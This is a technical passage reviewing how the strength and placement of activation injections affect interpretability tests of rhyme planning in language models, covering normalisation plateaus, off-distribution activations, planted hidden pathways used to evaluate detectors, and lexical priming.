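A small injected vector can fade before it reaches the output. Ameisen and colleagues note that the residual stream in many models grows exponentially in length from layer to layer, and they saw the same in their own 18-layer research model. If a researcher injects at $r = 1$ in an early layer and the stream later becomes ten times longer, the vector's relative strength drops to 0.1 unless some layer amplifies it. Previously inactive parts of the network may also respond to the injection and dampen it.

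What remains has to compete with every other token. If each unit of strength raises the target word's log-odds by $\beta$, and $\ell_0$ is the log-odds without an injection, the word's probability is

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_0+\beta s)}}.$$

This curve is flat at first, rises steeply around $s = -\ell_0/\beta$, and flattens again near 1. Real models follow it only roughly, because normalisation and later layers keep the log-odds from being exactly linear in $s$. Still, a sudden onset needs no special explanation, since a steady rise in the log-odds will seem to have no effect at first and then a large one.

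The strength needed also depends on how unlikely the word was before the injection. In Jacopin's Gemma example, "around" starts at a probability of $4.8 \times 10^{-8}$. To reach even odds with the same $\beta$, it needs 3.7 times as much strength as a word that starts at 1%. A lower starting probability might also explain why Lindsey and colleagues needed larger injections for capitals of places that are not US states.

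A threshold can also make a position sweep look more selective than it is. Suppose a word has log-odds of $-10$, and an injection raises them by 12 at the line break and by 6 at another token. The word's probability becomes 88% and 1.8% respectively. The line break has only twice the influence, but on a plot of the probabilities the injection would appear to work only there. A stronger injection would make the effect at the second position visible. Since the strength in the Haiku sweep is unknown, its single peak could partly be due to this effect, although the plot would look the same if the other positions had no influence at all.

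A weak injection can therefore leave an existing plan in place, so that the model appears not to have one. It can also make a site with only modestly more influence than others look like the only planning site.

### How strong injections garble text

At $r = 3$, a line break keeps only 32% of its original content after normalisation. The lost content may include information the rest of the line depends on, such as the rhyme or the fact that a poem is under way.

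Strong injections can also interfere with attention. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier position, and it computes the key from the normalised activation there. If the injected direction dominates the activation, it can dominate the key too. Heads that normally attend to the line break may then stop doing so, and others may attend to it unhelpfully. Raising the strength can therefore make the injected word less likely at the end of the line, because the heads that would have carried the information there no longer read it from the line break. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed at their undisturbed values in their perturbation tests, which prevents this problem. The strengths they use are therefore a poor guide to how strong an injection can be before it disrupts a model whose attention is free to change.

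For some models, every injection strength may be either too weak or too strong. If raising the strength makes the text break down before the injected word becomes likely, the test can't detect a plan in that model.

Jacopin looked for such a breakdown when he injected words at the line break and let the models write the next line. With the smaller Gemma transcoder, the share of lines that repeated a word three or more times rose from 2.6% to 3.5%, a difference well within chance. The share fell from 0.4% to 0.2% in Llama and from 2.6% to 0.7% with the larger Gemma transcoder. The variety of words hardly changed. The clearest difference was in line length, which fell from an average of 7.4 words to 6.1 with the smaller Gemma transcoder.

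These measures would miss other kinds of damage. When Jacopin only suppressed features in Qwen3-0.6B, the most likely line was "soles, and the joy of the occasion", which starts partway through a phrase but doesn't repeat any word three times. He also ran the checks at only one strength per combination, either 10 or 25, so they don't show at what strength the text would start to degrade.

Testing many injection strengths can show how the intended effect and the damage to the model's output each change with strength. In 2024, Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* plotted bias and accuracy over steering factors from $-5$ to $5$, using BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social bias. Steering with a feature for neutrality and impartiality reduced bias but also made the answers less accurate. Accuracy also fell somewhat with a feature for gender norms and discrimination, but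 other features left it largely unchanged, so the damage at a given factor depends on the feature. A planning study would need to plot the quality of the generated lines instead, because accuracy on set questions doesn't measure whether writing is coherent.

The difficulty is partly that researchers usually judge steering from the finished text. The internal factors behind its success or failure "remain poorly understood", according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026). The paper examines whether signals inside the model, including one based on the entropy of its predictions, can diagnose when steering is reliable. In planning experiments, such a signal might help distinguish an injection the model failed to act on from one that damaged its processing.

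### The strengths in published tests

| Test | Strength | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, poems | none documented | unknown |
| Lindsey and colleagues, antonym to synonym | 6, with a switch at about 4 | natural activation |
| Ameisen and colleagues, acronyms | −1, and −5 for one group of features | natural activation |
| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | −3 for the old rhyme, 7 for the new one | natural activation |
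| Hanna and Ameisen, "a" or "an" | 0 to remove a feature, 5 to boost it | natural activation |
| Maar and colleagues, couplets | 1.5 | difference between two average activations |
| Jacopin, couplets and four-line poems | 0.5 to 100 | decoder direction |

For the poems, Jacopin points out that the Haiku study gives no baseline probabilities either, and that its figures are interactive rather than numeric. Anyone repeating the experiment must therefore guess the injection strength, which is the most important setting. In the antonym test, the switch happened at about the same strength in English, French and Chinese, so the final strength of six was not close to the point of failure.

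Nearly all of these strengths are well above the natural level. In their methods paper, Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". Setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the output, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. When they add a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often use much more than its typical activation. They suspect such strong interventions are necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

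Suppose the features that a researcher has found carry a quarter of a rhyme's influence, and that the effects add up. Setting those features to zero removes that quarter. Setting them to −3 times their original value subtracts four times as much, which cancels the rhyme's influence completely. The −3 in Hanna and Ameisen's couplets could therefore be about the right strength for removing the original rhyme. Under the same assumption, a multiplier of 7 would give the new rhyme 1.75 times its normal influence.

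Some evidence suggests that missing features are part of the reason. Hanna and Ameisen write that their rule for finding rhyme features has only moderate recall, so it misses many of them. In the acronym test, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Suppressing the feature group for saying an A in second place had little effect at −1 and a visible effect at −5. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this partly to the group's size, since it contained one feature and the group for saying a D contained six.

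But an injection that worked only by forcing the model into an unusual state would also need a large multiplier. Adding the missing features should distinguish the two explanations. If the original set was incomplete, the larger set should work at a multiplier closer to 1, whereas if the effect depends on the unusual state, adding features at their natural level should not help.

### The response curves in small open models

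Jacopin ran his position sweeps at injection strengths of 0.5, 1, 2.5, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100. The best strength was 25 for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-0.6B with the 16,000-feature transcoder. For the other four combinations of model and transcoder, it was 1, 2.5, 5 and 10.

Different units may explain part of this spread, because a strength of 25 can mean a different vector length in each transcoder. Units can't explain all of it, because the best strength also varied within a single transcoder. With the same 20,000-feature transcoder in Qwen3-0.6B, it was 1 for one rhyme and 10 for another. The injected feature and the target word differed between the two rhymes, and either could shift the best strength. All four combinations with lower best strengths also had tiny effects that never showed up in the text, so their "best" strength is only the one where a tiny effect was largest.

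He reports that as the injection strength increases, the effect rises and then levels off in some combinations, rises and then falls in others, and declines in one. The effect declines for Qwen3-0.6B with the "-teen" rhyme, where it was greatest at a strength of 1. Testing that combination only at 25 would have underestimated the effect, and testing Gemma only at 1 would have missed most of it.

Normalisation would produce a plateau of this kind, since the injected content can't exceed 100%. For Gemma, raising the strength from 10 to 25 increased the probability of "around" only from 0.457 to 0.482. For Llama, the probability was 0.853 at 25, against 0.777 at 10 in Jacopin's earlier study. That comparison is less reliable, because a software change lowered the earlier figure from 0.777 to 0.687 with identical model weights, a larger difference than the apparent gain from the extra strength.

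The full grid is most useful for interpreting the negative result at the line break. An injection tested at only one strength might fail there because it was too weak or too strong. Jacopin tested a 200-fold range of strengths and found no effect there, although the same vectors worked at the last token in Gemma and Llama. A poorly chosen strength is therefore unlikely to explain the failures in those two models. In the Qwen3 combinations with tiny effects, the injection barely worked anywhere, so the flat curve at the line break is weaker evidence.

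### One multiplier for different models

Maar and colleagues used a multiplier of 1.5 for all 23 of their models. With their mean-difference vectors, a multiplier of 1 moves the average activation for the old rhyme family exactly onto the average for the new one, and 1.5 overshoots by half the distance. They explain in a footnote that 1 often works, but 1.5 or 2 gave a more consistent effect, perhaps because the larger size makes up for errors in estimating the vector.

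Jacopin repeated the test on three of the models and measured the lengths of the vectors, which were 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. With a multiplier of 1.5, the added vectors have lengths of 6, 17 and 174. He concludes that the original study's comparisons between models do not control for this difference in scale.

Jacopin compares only the absolute lengths of the three vectors, which don't establish that the injections differed in relative strength. The vector in Gemma is 29 times as long as the one in the smaller Llama model, but if Gemma's activations are also 29 times as long, the relative strength is the same. Mean differences already correct for scale in part. If every activation in a model were ten times as long, the average difference between rhyme families would be too, and $r$ would stay the same. To compare relative strength, one has to divide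 each vector's length by the typical length of an activation at the same layer and position.

Jacopin's attempt to equalise the models has the same problem. Steering lowered the rhyme rate from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, whereas a multiplier of 1 raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. He reports that the direction of the effect still differed when he matched the added length, which is the multiplier times the length of the vector. But to give Gemma the added length of 6 that the smaller Llama model receives, the multiplier would have to be about 0.05. If Gemma's activations are much longer than Llama's, matching the added length makes the injections less equal in strength relative to the activations.

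Jacopin's replication is also small. Six lines in the larger Llama model changed from rhyming to not rhyming, a drop of 30 percentage points, which implies a sample of about 20 lines. Damage to the model would also lower the rhyme rate. Maar and colleagues counted how often the line ended in the new rhyme family, which is better evidence because there is no reason to expect damage to favour that family. Jacopin also steered at a fixed layer, 80% of the way through each model. He describes this as the exact original protocol, but Maar and colleagues write that they chose the most effective layer and position for each pair of rhymes, and that steering at the last word typically worked in lower layers.

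### Choosing the strength after seeing the result

Researchers often look for a strength that works and report the result at that strength. Hanna and Ameisen found their strengths of −3 and 7 by manual search. For each group of features in the acronym test, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers that suppressed the output most. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an intervention can work, but it makes the reported success rate too high.

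Reporting only the injection strength that scored best overstates the effect. Suppose a line ends on the injected word 20% of the time at every strength, and a researcher tests eight strengths on separate samples of 25 poems. The highest of the eight rates will be about 32% on average, but the same strength tested on 25 new poems will average 20%.

Chance variation between injection strengths can't account for most of the 70% figure for the Haiku poems. If Lindsey and colleagues injected both words into all 25 poems, making 50 runs, and reported the best of eight strengths, a success rate of about 60% at every strength would have been enough to produce the 70%. The paper doesn't indicate whether they tuned the strength on these poems.

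Tuning the strength can also favour the wrong explanation, and a larger sample doesn't correct this. A researcher who picks the strength that most often puts "green" at the end of the line will tend to choose strong injections, because these can override whatever the model was going to write. The chosen strength may then be too high to show whether the model writes its lines to lead up to a word it has already selected. Requiring coherent text reduces this problem, but it also selects for lines that look planned. Hanna and Ameisen, who discard incoherent outputs in their story test, describe the effect there as "sensitive to steering strength".

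Control injections need the same search over strengths. Jacopin injected his random features and directions at a strength of 25, which was the best value for the real features in those combinations. A random feature might have had its largest effect at a different strength. This probably doesn't matter in Gemma and Llama, where the real features were far more effective, but in Qwen3-0.6B they were only four times as effective.

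One remedy is to publish the whole response curve, showing the probability of the injected word, whether the original rhyme survives and the quality of the text at each strength. Readers then don't have to trust the choice of a single value. If a model plans, there should ideally be a range of strengths in which the ending changes and the line remains well formed. If the word appears only after the text starts to break down, that would suggest the injection is forcing the word or disrupting the model instead of changing a plan.

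The other remedy is to choose the strength on one set of prompts and report results on another. Maar and colleagues estimated their vectors on 85 first lines per rhyme family and tested them on 20 others. This split keeps errors in the vectors from biasing the success rate, but it guards against bias from the choice of layer and position only if they also compared those on the first set. Jacopin fixed the strength at 25 for Gemma and Llama after the search on one prompt, then applied it to three more prompts for each model. The effect again peaked at the last token on all of them. If activations on the new prompts differ much in length, it is better to fix the relative strength $r$ and let $s$ vary.

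## Activations the model would not produce by itself

Relative strength measures how far an injection moves an activation, but not whether the model ever produces the resulting activation on ordinary text. If it never does, the injection may make a line end on "green" through an off-distribution mechanism rather than a plan.

### States outside the natural distribution

The natural distribution of activations at a given layer and position is the set of states a model produces there on ordinary text, and how often it produces each. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call a changed activation divergent if it lies outside the states that naturally occur for the intended outcome. If a researcher injects "green" at a line break, the relevant comparison is with activations at line breaks before lines that the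 model ends on "green" by itself. An activation that is normal at a line break in prose could still be divergent by this standard.

An intervention can easily produce an unnatural state even when each part of that state is natural. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the natural states fill a disc of radius $R$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the natural state $(R, 0)$ and the second from $(0, R)$ gives $(R, R)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41R$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between natural states always gives another natural state only if every combination of natural coordinate values is natural. That condition is unlikely to hold for rhymes, because the word planned for the end of the second line normally rhymes with the end of the first, and injecting "green" after "grab it" breaks that match.

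Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in real language models under three methods: adding mean differences, replacing activations with a sparse dictionary's reconstruction of them, and swapping learned directions between two runs. All three moved the activations further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. The dictionary did so even though no one changed a feature, because its reconstruction is imperfect. Planning tests avoid this reconstruction error when they add only the change in the features' contribution and leave the rest of the activation alone.

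Fluent text doesn't show that the activation was natural. The researcher usually changes only one position, but the model still calculates the activations at other positions from real words, and much of the new line's grammar depends on those activations. Once the model has written "green", the word is an ordinary token, whatever internal state led to it. Jacopin found little change in repetition or vocabulary when he used 10 or 25 times a feature's decoder direction to inject words at the line break, but those checks don't test whether the model's internal states were normal.

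### What the distance measures compare

The simplest measures compare an activation $h$ with its changed version $h'$. The norm ratio $|h'|/|h|$ compares their lengths. For an injection of relative strength $r$ at an angle with cosine $c$ to $h$, it is the factor $\sqrt{1+2rc+r^2}$ given earlier. The cosine between $h'$ and $h$ measures how far the direction has turned:

$$\cos(h',h) = \frac{1+rc}{\sqrt{1+2rc+r^2}}.$$

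Both measures depend only on $r$ and $c$, so a random vector of the same length and at the same angle to $h$ would score exactly the same as a perfect copy of the model's plan. They measure how large a change was, but not whether the model would produce the resulting state by itself.

The cosine between an activation before and after injection is easier to interpret alongside the cosines between natural activations. Injecting a vector at $r = 0.3$ and a right angle gives a cosine of 0.96. Jacopin compared line breaks from pairs of poems that differ only in the preceding word, and found that in Gemma 2 2B the cosine between two such natural activations could be as low as 0.925, which makes 0.96 unremarkable. In Gemma 3 27B, however, a cosine of 0.96 would be very unusual. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that 90% of natural pairs at a line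 break in that model had cosines between 0.998 and 1.000. A large component shared by all activations could explain such high values, because it would dominate the cosine and hide differences in the rest of the vector.

Other measures compare the changed activation with a collection of natural ones.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio | Length before and after | Any change of direction |
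| Cosine with the original | Direction before and after | Changes in length, and whether the new direction occurs naturally |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | The changed activation and the closest natural one on record | A small change that later layers react to strongly |
| Local PCA distance | The changed activation and a flat surface fitted through neighbouring natural ones | A state on that surface but far beyond the natural ones |
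| Earth mover's distance | A whole set of changed activations and a set of natural ones | A few extreme states in a mostly normal set |

The local PCA distance can miss injections at several times a feature's natural activation. If natural activations already vary along the feature's direction, even a large multiple may stay on the fitted surface. Measures that rely on recorded states can also wrongly flag a natural state because it is missing from the record. No distance measured at the injection site can show how later layers use the difference.

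### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergence has no effect on what follows. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, and the unusual part $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h+v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.$$

Grant and colleagues call divergence from the model's own activations harmless for claims about a step's output if it doesn't affect that output, and they extend the idea to the whole remainder of the network. An injection that changes the last word of a line can't consist entirely of a vector that has no effect on the output, but it can include one. Distance measures will count that irrelevant part too.

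They call divergence pernicious when it undermines the claim that the intervention is meant to support. This can happen through a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural states in a given context but becomes active after an intervention and affects the output. A hidden pathway is a serious objection to the claim that Haiku normally uses a direction to plan, but not to the claim that injecting that direction can make Haiku write "green".

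Grant and colleagues give an example small enough to calculate by hand. A network receives four numbers and passes them to three ReLU units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75x_1+0.25x_2+0.5x_4-0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ x_2-0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\ x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)$$

The model answers A if the sum of its units is positive and B otherwise. Each answer has two natural inputs. The average A input minus the average B input is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding this vector to the B inputs should turn them into A inputs.

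| Input | $x$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both answers change to A, so the intervention appears to work. In case 1 it works only through $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural input, whereas in case 2 it works through $u_1$, which the network also uses on a natural A input. Grant and colleagues attribute the effect in general to the hidden unit, but their numbers support this only for case 1. The same vector can therefore act through a hidden pathway or an ordinary unit, depending on the starting point.

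As a check, they move the steered activation to the nearest point between the natural A states and see whether the effect remains. Here it disappears, which they take to confirm that divergence caused it. But the check also removes the effect in case 2, where the hidden unit played no part. Both steered inputs move to $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the midpoint of the two A inputs, and the network doesn't output A there either. Since an average of natural states needn't be a natural state, a hidden pathway is only one of several possible reasons for an effect to disappear under this kind of projection.

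Maar and colleagues also steered with mean differences, so some of their new rhymes could in principle have come from units that are inactive in ordinary couplets. Counting the endings wouldn't reveal this. The toy network shows only that such an effect is possible, since Grant and colleagues chose its weights to produce it.

An intervention can also leave a dormant change, which has no visible effect in the contexts a researcher tests but alters the output in others. To show this, Grant and colleagues added a third answer, C, and a context signal that favours it. After steering in case 1, the leftover activity of $u_3$ also favours C, so the network switches to C once the context signal exceeds 0.75. Without steering, the threshold calculated from the network's equations is 1.25, though Grant and colleagues give only a looser lower bound of 1. A test with a signal below 0.75 would therefore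 miss the change. Similarly, an injection that produces good "green" lines in 25 poems may have a different effect in another metre. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting any divergence that could affect the output, but concede that nobody can test every context.

### Training an intervention to stay close

Their remedy applies to distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which directions of an activation to swap between two runs. They add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, for moving away from natural states that already have the intended properties. If $\hat{h}$ is the changed activation and $h_{CL}$ the average of those natural states, the penalty is

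$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}|\hat{h}-h_{CL}|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h},h_{CL}).$$

In a seven-billion-parameter language model, giving this penalty a small weight reduced the divergence without making the swaps less accurate. In an artificial classification task, training only on a version of the penalty cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions learned this way also worked better on classes left out of training. In these tests, larger divergence was associated with worse transfer, so researchers have a practical reason to keep divergence small.

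The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence. A small remaining divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for identifying harmful divergence.

In a couplet, $h_{CL}$ could be the average activation at line breaks before lines that the model ends on "green" without help. A fixed decoder direction $d$ leaves nothing to train except the strength. The strength that brings the activation closest to the average is

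$$s = \frac{d\cdot(h_{CL}-h)}{|d|^2}.$$

A researcher could calculate this value before seeing any results, to avoid tuning the strength for success. If the injection works only at several times this value, the researcher should suspect an unnatural route, although the missing features discussed earlier could also explain the result.

### Planted pathways as a test of detectors

In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that swapping part of an activation can produce the intended change in a model's output through a dormant parallel pathway. In 2024, Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice. Such disagreements are hard to settle on a real model, because nobody knows in advance which successful interventions used the model's own mechanism.

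Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, get around this by planting hidden pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two simple choices: "is" or "are" after a noun phrase, and "he" or "she" after a sentence about, say, a king. To each model they added units of the form

$$a(x) = \max(0,\ u\cdot x-b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP layer and $u$ a chosen direction. They set $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u\cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. Every planted unit is therefore silent on all those prompts, and the model's answers stay the same until an intervention pushes $x$ past the threshold.

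After each intervention, Liu and Chen switch the planted pathways off and run the model again. If the intervention gave the intended answer and the answer now flips back, they label the intervention a wrong-mechanism success. They did this for about 1.4 million interventions.

The pathways came in four types. One consisted of new silent units, another drove a single existing neuron outside its normal range, and a third did the same to 64 neurons. The hardest type, called in-range, spread its influence over 128 existing neurons and kept each within its normal range, so only the combination was unusual.

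Distance from natural states, measured at the site of the intervention, was a poor way to detect wrong-mechanism successes. Liu and Chen scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On the "he" or "she" task, nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, and neither exceeded 0.62 anywhere. A score below 0.5 means that wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. The planted units fire only a little above their natural maximum, which probably strengthens this pattern, and pathways in unmodified models may be harder to trigger. Even so, a short distance from natural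 states is not enough to show that an injection worked through the genuine mechanism.

Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at the layers after the intervention instead. For every MLP neuron there, they record the range of values in natural runs that gave the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention while forcing each neuron to stay within that range. Let $LD$ be the difference between the logits of the two answers after the intervention, and $LD_\Pi$ the difference with the neurons held in range. Then

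$$HPC = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(LD)\,(LD-LD_\Pi)\right)}{\text{median natural } |LD|}.$$

An HPC of 1 means that the restriction removed as much support for the answer as the model typically has for its natural answers. HPC is close to zero if the result barely depends on unusual neuron values, even if the injected activation was very unusual.

For the three types of pathway that push individual units or neurons out of range, HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model. The test is easiest for new silent units, because Liu and Chen define the correct label by switching the units off, and holding them at zero is almost the same operation. They therefore treat these three types as sanity checks.

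In-range pathways are a more serious test. Liu and Chen also tried a variant that moves the activity of each later layer towards nearby natural patterns before restricting it. The AUROC for in-range pathways was:

| Model | "He" or "she", range only | "He" or "she", with natural patterns | "Is" or "are", range only | "Is" or "are", with natural patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
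| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The variant helps in the three larger models, but it remains at chance on one task in Qwen. A planning intervention could create an unusual combination of activations without pushing any single neuron out of range.

Searching for an effective intervention makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS with the easier types of pathway in place, 81% to 100% of its successes on "he" or "she" relied mostly on the planted pathways. When they penalised unusual activity in GPT-2's later layers during training, that share fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate dropped only from 94–98% to 87–89%. A researcher who picks the feature, layer and strength that produce the most "green" endings is running a much smaller search of the same kind and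 could also end up with a shortcut.

The results are more reassuring in models without planted pathways. Liu and Chen applied standard interventions, including mean differences at up to five times their natural size, and at most 0.8% of successes in any category had an HPC above 1. But when they kept DAS away from the main direction that carries the answer in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on "is" or "are" had an HPC above 1. They call these successes candidates, because later layers may compensate when the detector restricts neurons, which would distort the measurement.

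The same threshold, applied to the planted pathways, caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the easier types, but never more than 2.6% for in-range pathways. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence that neurons are not being driven far out of range, but almost no evidence against unusual combinations of in-range activations.

HPC would need changes before it could test a couplet, because it restricts neurons only at the final position. An injection at the line break reaches the rhyme through attention, possibly through several words in between. A researcher would have to collect enough natural lines ending in "green", record the normal ranges at each position, and restrict the neurons throughout the line. The line's wording can also change, so it would be simplest to start by keeping the words before the rhyme fixed.

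### When suppression has nothing to suppress

Jacopin's intervention worked best at the last token of the prompt, where the features he suppressed were already zero. Setting such a feature to $-25$ adds the vector $-25d$, where $d$ is the feature's decoder direction. No text could make the feature contribute this vector, because the feature's value can't be negative.

This doesn't prove that the resulting activation was off-distribution. Attention layers and other features may write vectors that point against $d$, so the residual stream as a whole could point that way naturally. Jacopin doesn't report how far his steered activations were from natural ones, which would settle this. Either way, the added negative vector could make the old rhyme less likely even in a model with no plan.

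In Gemma and Llama, the steered features were inactive at every position he checked. The one exception was Qwen3-1.7B with the rhyme "-ation", where two of the features he suppressed were active at line breaks, with values between 0.11 and 0.53. Suppression could therefore remove existing activity. Intervening at the line break still had no effect, but this model barely responded at any position with this rhyme, so the result is a poor test of whether the line break carries a plan.

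Strongly suppressing an active feature does more than remove it. Hanna and Ameisen moved the old rhyme's features from $a$ to $-3a$, so a quarter of the added vector removed them and the rest pushed them below zero, the lowest value they can have. Besides making up for missing features, that extra push could act through a hidden pathway. Reporting the result at exactly zero alongside the stronger setting would help separate the effect of removal from that of the extra push.

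### A shift check at a target and a control position

Kumaran and colleagues used a check that planning studies could borrow. They asked whether Gemma 3 27B estimates its confidence in an answer before it is asked to. The candidate storage site is the line break directly after the answer, from which the model would later retrieve the estimate. This resembles the question about couplets, since both concern information stored at a line break for later use.

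In one study, researchers built a steering vector from the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence trials. Adding it at the line break changed the model's reported confidence, but adding the corresponding vector at the next token had no effect. To test whether this was simply because the disturbance was more unusual at the line break, they measured the shift at both positions in layer 25, where the effect was near its peak.

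| Position | Strength | Cosine with unsteered activation | Norm ratio | Natural cosine, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line break after the answer | 2 | 0.999 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 0.998 |
| Line break after the answer | 5 | 0.992 to 0.994 | 0.91 to 1.10 | 0.998 |
| Next token | 2 | 0.998 to 0.999 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 0.997 |
| Next token | 5 | 0.993 to 0.995 | 0.91 to 1.10 | 0.997 |

Steering shifted the activations at the line break and the next token by almost the same amount, but only the shift at the line break changed the reported confidence. This counts strongly against generic disruption, because if any disturbance of that size altered the answer, steering at the next token should have done so too. The same contrast appeared in an experiment that disrupted the answer tokens and then restored the original activation at a single position. The disruption had shifted both positions slightly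 and about equally, with cosines of 0.999, yet restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence and restoring the next token recovered none.

Kumaran and colleagues also describe the shifts as "well within" the natural range, but their figures contradict this for the stronger steering. All cosines exceed 0.99, but the natural 5th percentile is 0.997 or 0.998, and at strength 5 every cosine falls below it. A cosine of 0.992 corresponds to a turn of about 7 degrees, compared with less than 4 degrees at the edge of the natural range. The norm ratios at strength 5 stay just inside their natural range. At strength 2, both measures are within the natural range, and since steering also had an effect at strength 1, the main conclusion doesn't depend on the stronger setting. According to the main text, the check covered four types of intervention, but the figures include only steering,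 patching and replacement with an average activation, and omit the experiment that swapped activations between trials.

Even the shifts at strength 2 could produce unnatural activations. The natural range comes from pairs of different trials, which differ in their questions, answers and much else. A steering vector makes a change of similar size along a single direction, and natural activations may vary far less in that direction. A more informative test would measure where natural activations lie along the steering direction and whether the steered ones go beyond them.

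The comparison also doesn't rule out that the line break has more influence on the output than the next token does, even if neither position stores an estimate of confidence. A hidden pathway that responds only to the line break would also pass the check.

For a couplet, the researcher would inject "green" at the line break and at a control position, and report how both shifts compare with natural activations from the same positions. If the shifts were equally unusual but only the injection at the line break changed the ending, generic damage would be an unlikely explanation. The researcher would still need to test the later layers to rule out a hidden pathway.

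## Lexical priming: when the injected word is simply said

Even if an injection leaves the network in an ordinary state, it may only make the injected word more likely. Language models tend to repeat words already in the text and to favour related ones. An injected word could appear in the output for similar reasons, without the model planning the text to lead to it.

### The direct route to the output

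If the injection is at the token just before the next prediction, the added vector can reach the output through the residual stream alone. As explained earlier, it then changes the logit of a token $v$ with unembedding vector $u_v$ by about $s(u_v \cdot d)$, provided that the final normalisation and later layers don't interfere. A rise that is equal for all tokens has no effect, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For a word $w$ with probability $p_w$, the log-odds therefore change by about

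$$\Delta \ln\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} \approx s\, d\cdot(u_w-\bar{u}),$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average unembedding vector of all the other tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. The word gains if $d$ points more towards its unembedding vector than towards those of its likely rivals.

The "around" example from Jacopin's position sweeps shows how large this push can be. At the last token of the prompt, the intervention raised the word's probability from $4.8 \times 10^{-8}$ to 0.482. In log-odds, the shift is

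$$\ln\frac{0.482}{0.518}-\ln\frac{4.8\times10^{-8}}{1-4.8\times10^{-8}} \approx -0.07+16.85 \approx 16.8,$$

which multiplies the odds by about 19 million. The intervention also suppressed two features for the expected rhyme, but weakening the competition can explain little of this. Even if it had eliminated a word that held 90% of the probability, an unlikely word like "around" would have become only ten times likelier, a shift of 2.3. Most of the rise must come from a higher score for "around" itself.

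Log-odds also make the weaker results easier to compare. In Qwen3-0.6B, the best effect reached a probability of only 0.009, but the log-odds shift was 10.4, about 60% of the shift in Gemma.

The formula fails at high strengths, probably because of the normalisation plateau described earlier. In Gemma, raising the strength from 10 to 25 added only 0.1 to the shift, whereas a linear relationship would have added 25. On the plateau, the probabilities depend on how much the direction favours each token relative to the others. This may be why the probability of "around" levelled off near 0.48, since a direction that favours one word often also favours its capitalised form and closely related words.

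### Features that respond to a word and features that say it

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. The paper studies sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features much as transcoders do but reconstruct the same activation instead of an MLP's output. It samples 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

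Both scores use the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction favours most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much the probability of the list's highest-ranked token rises when the feature is boosted after the neutral words "In my experience,". This score is discounted if the token's rank is low.

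Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in between both scores were low. About 60% of all features had an output score below 0.01, so a researcher who picks a feature because it responds to a word will often get one that can't make the model say that word.

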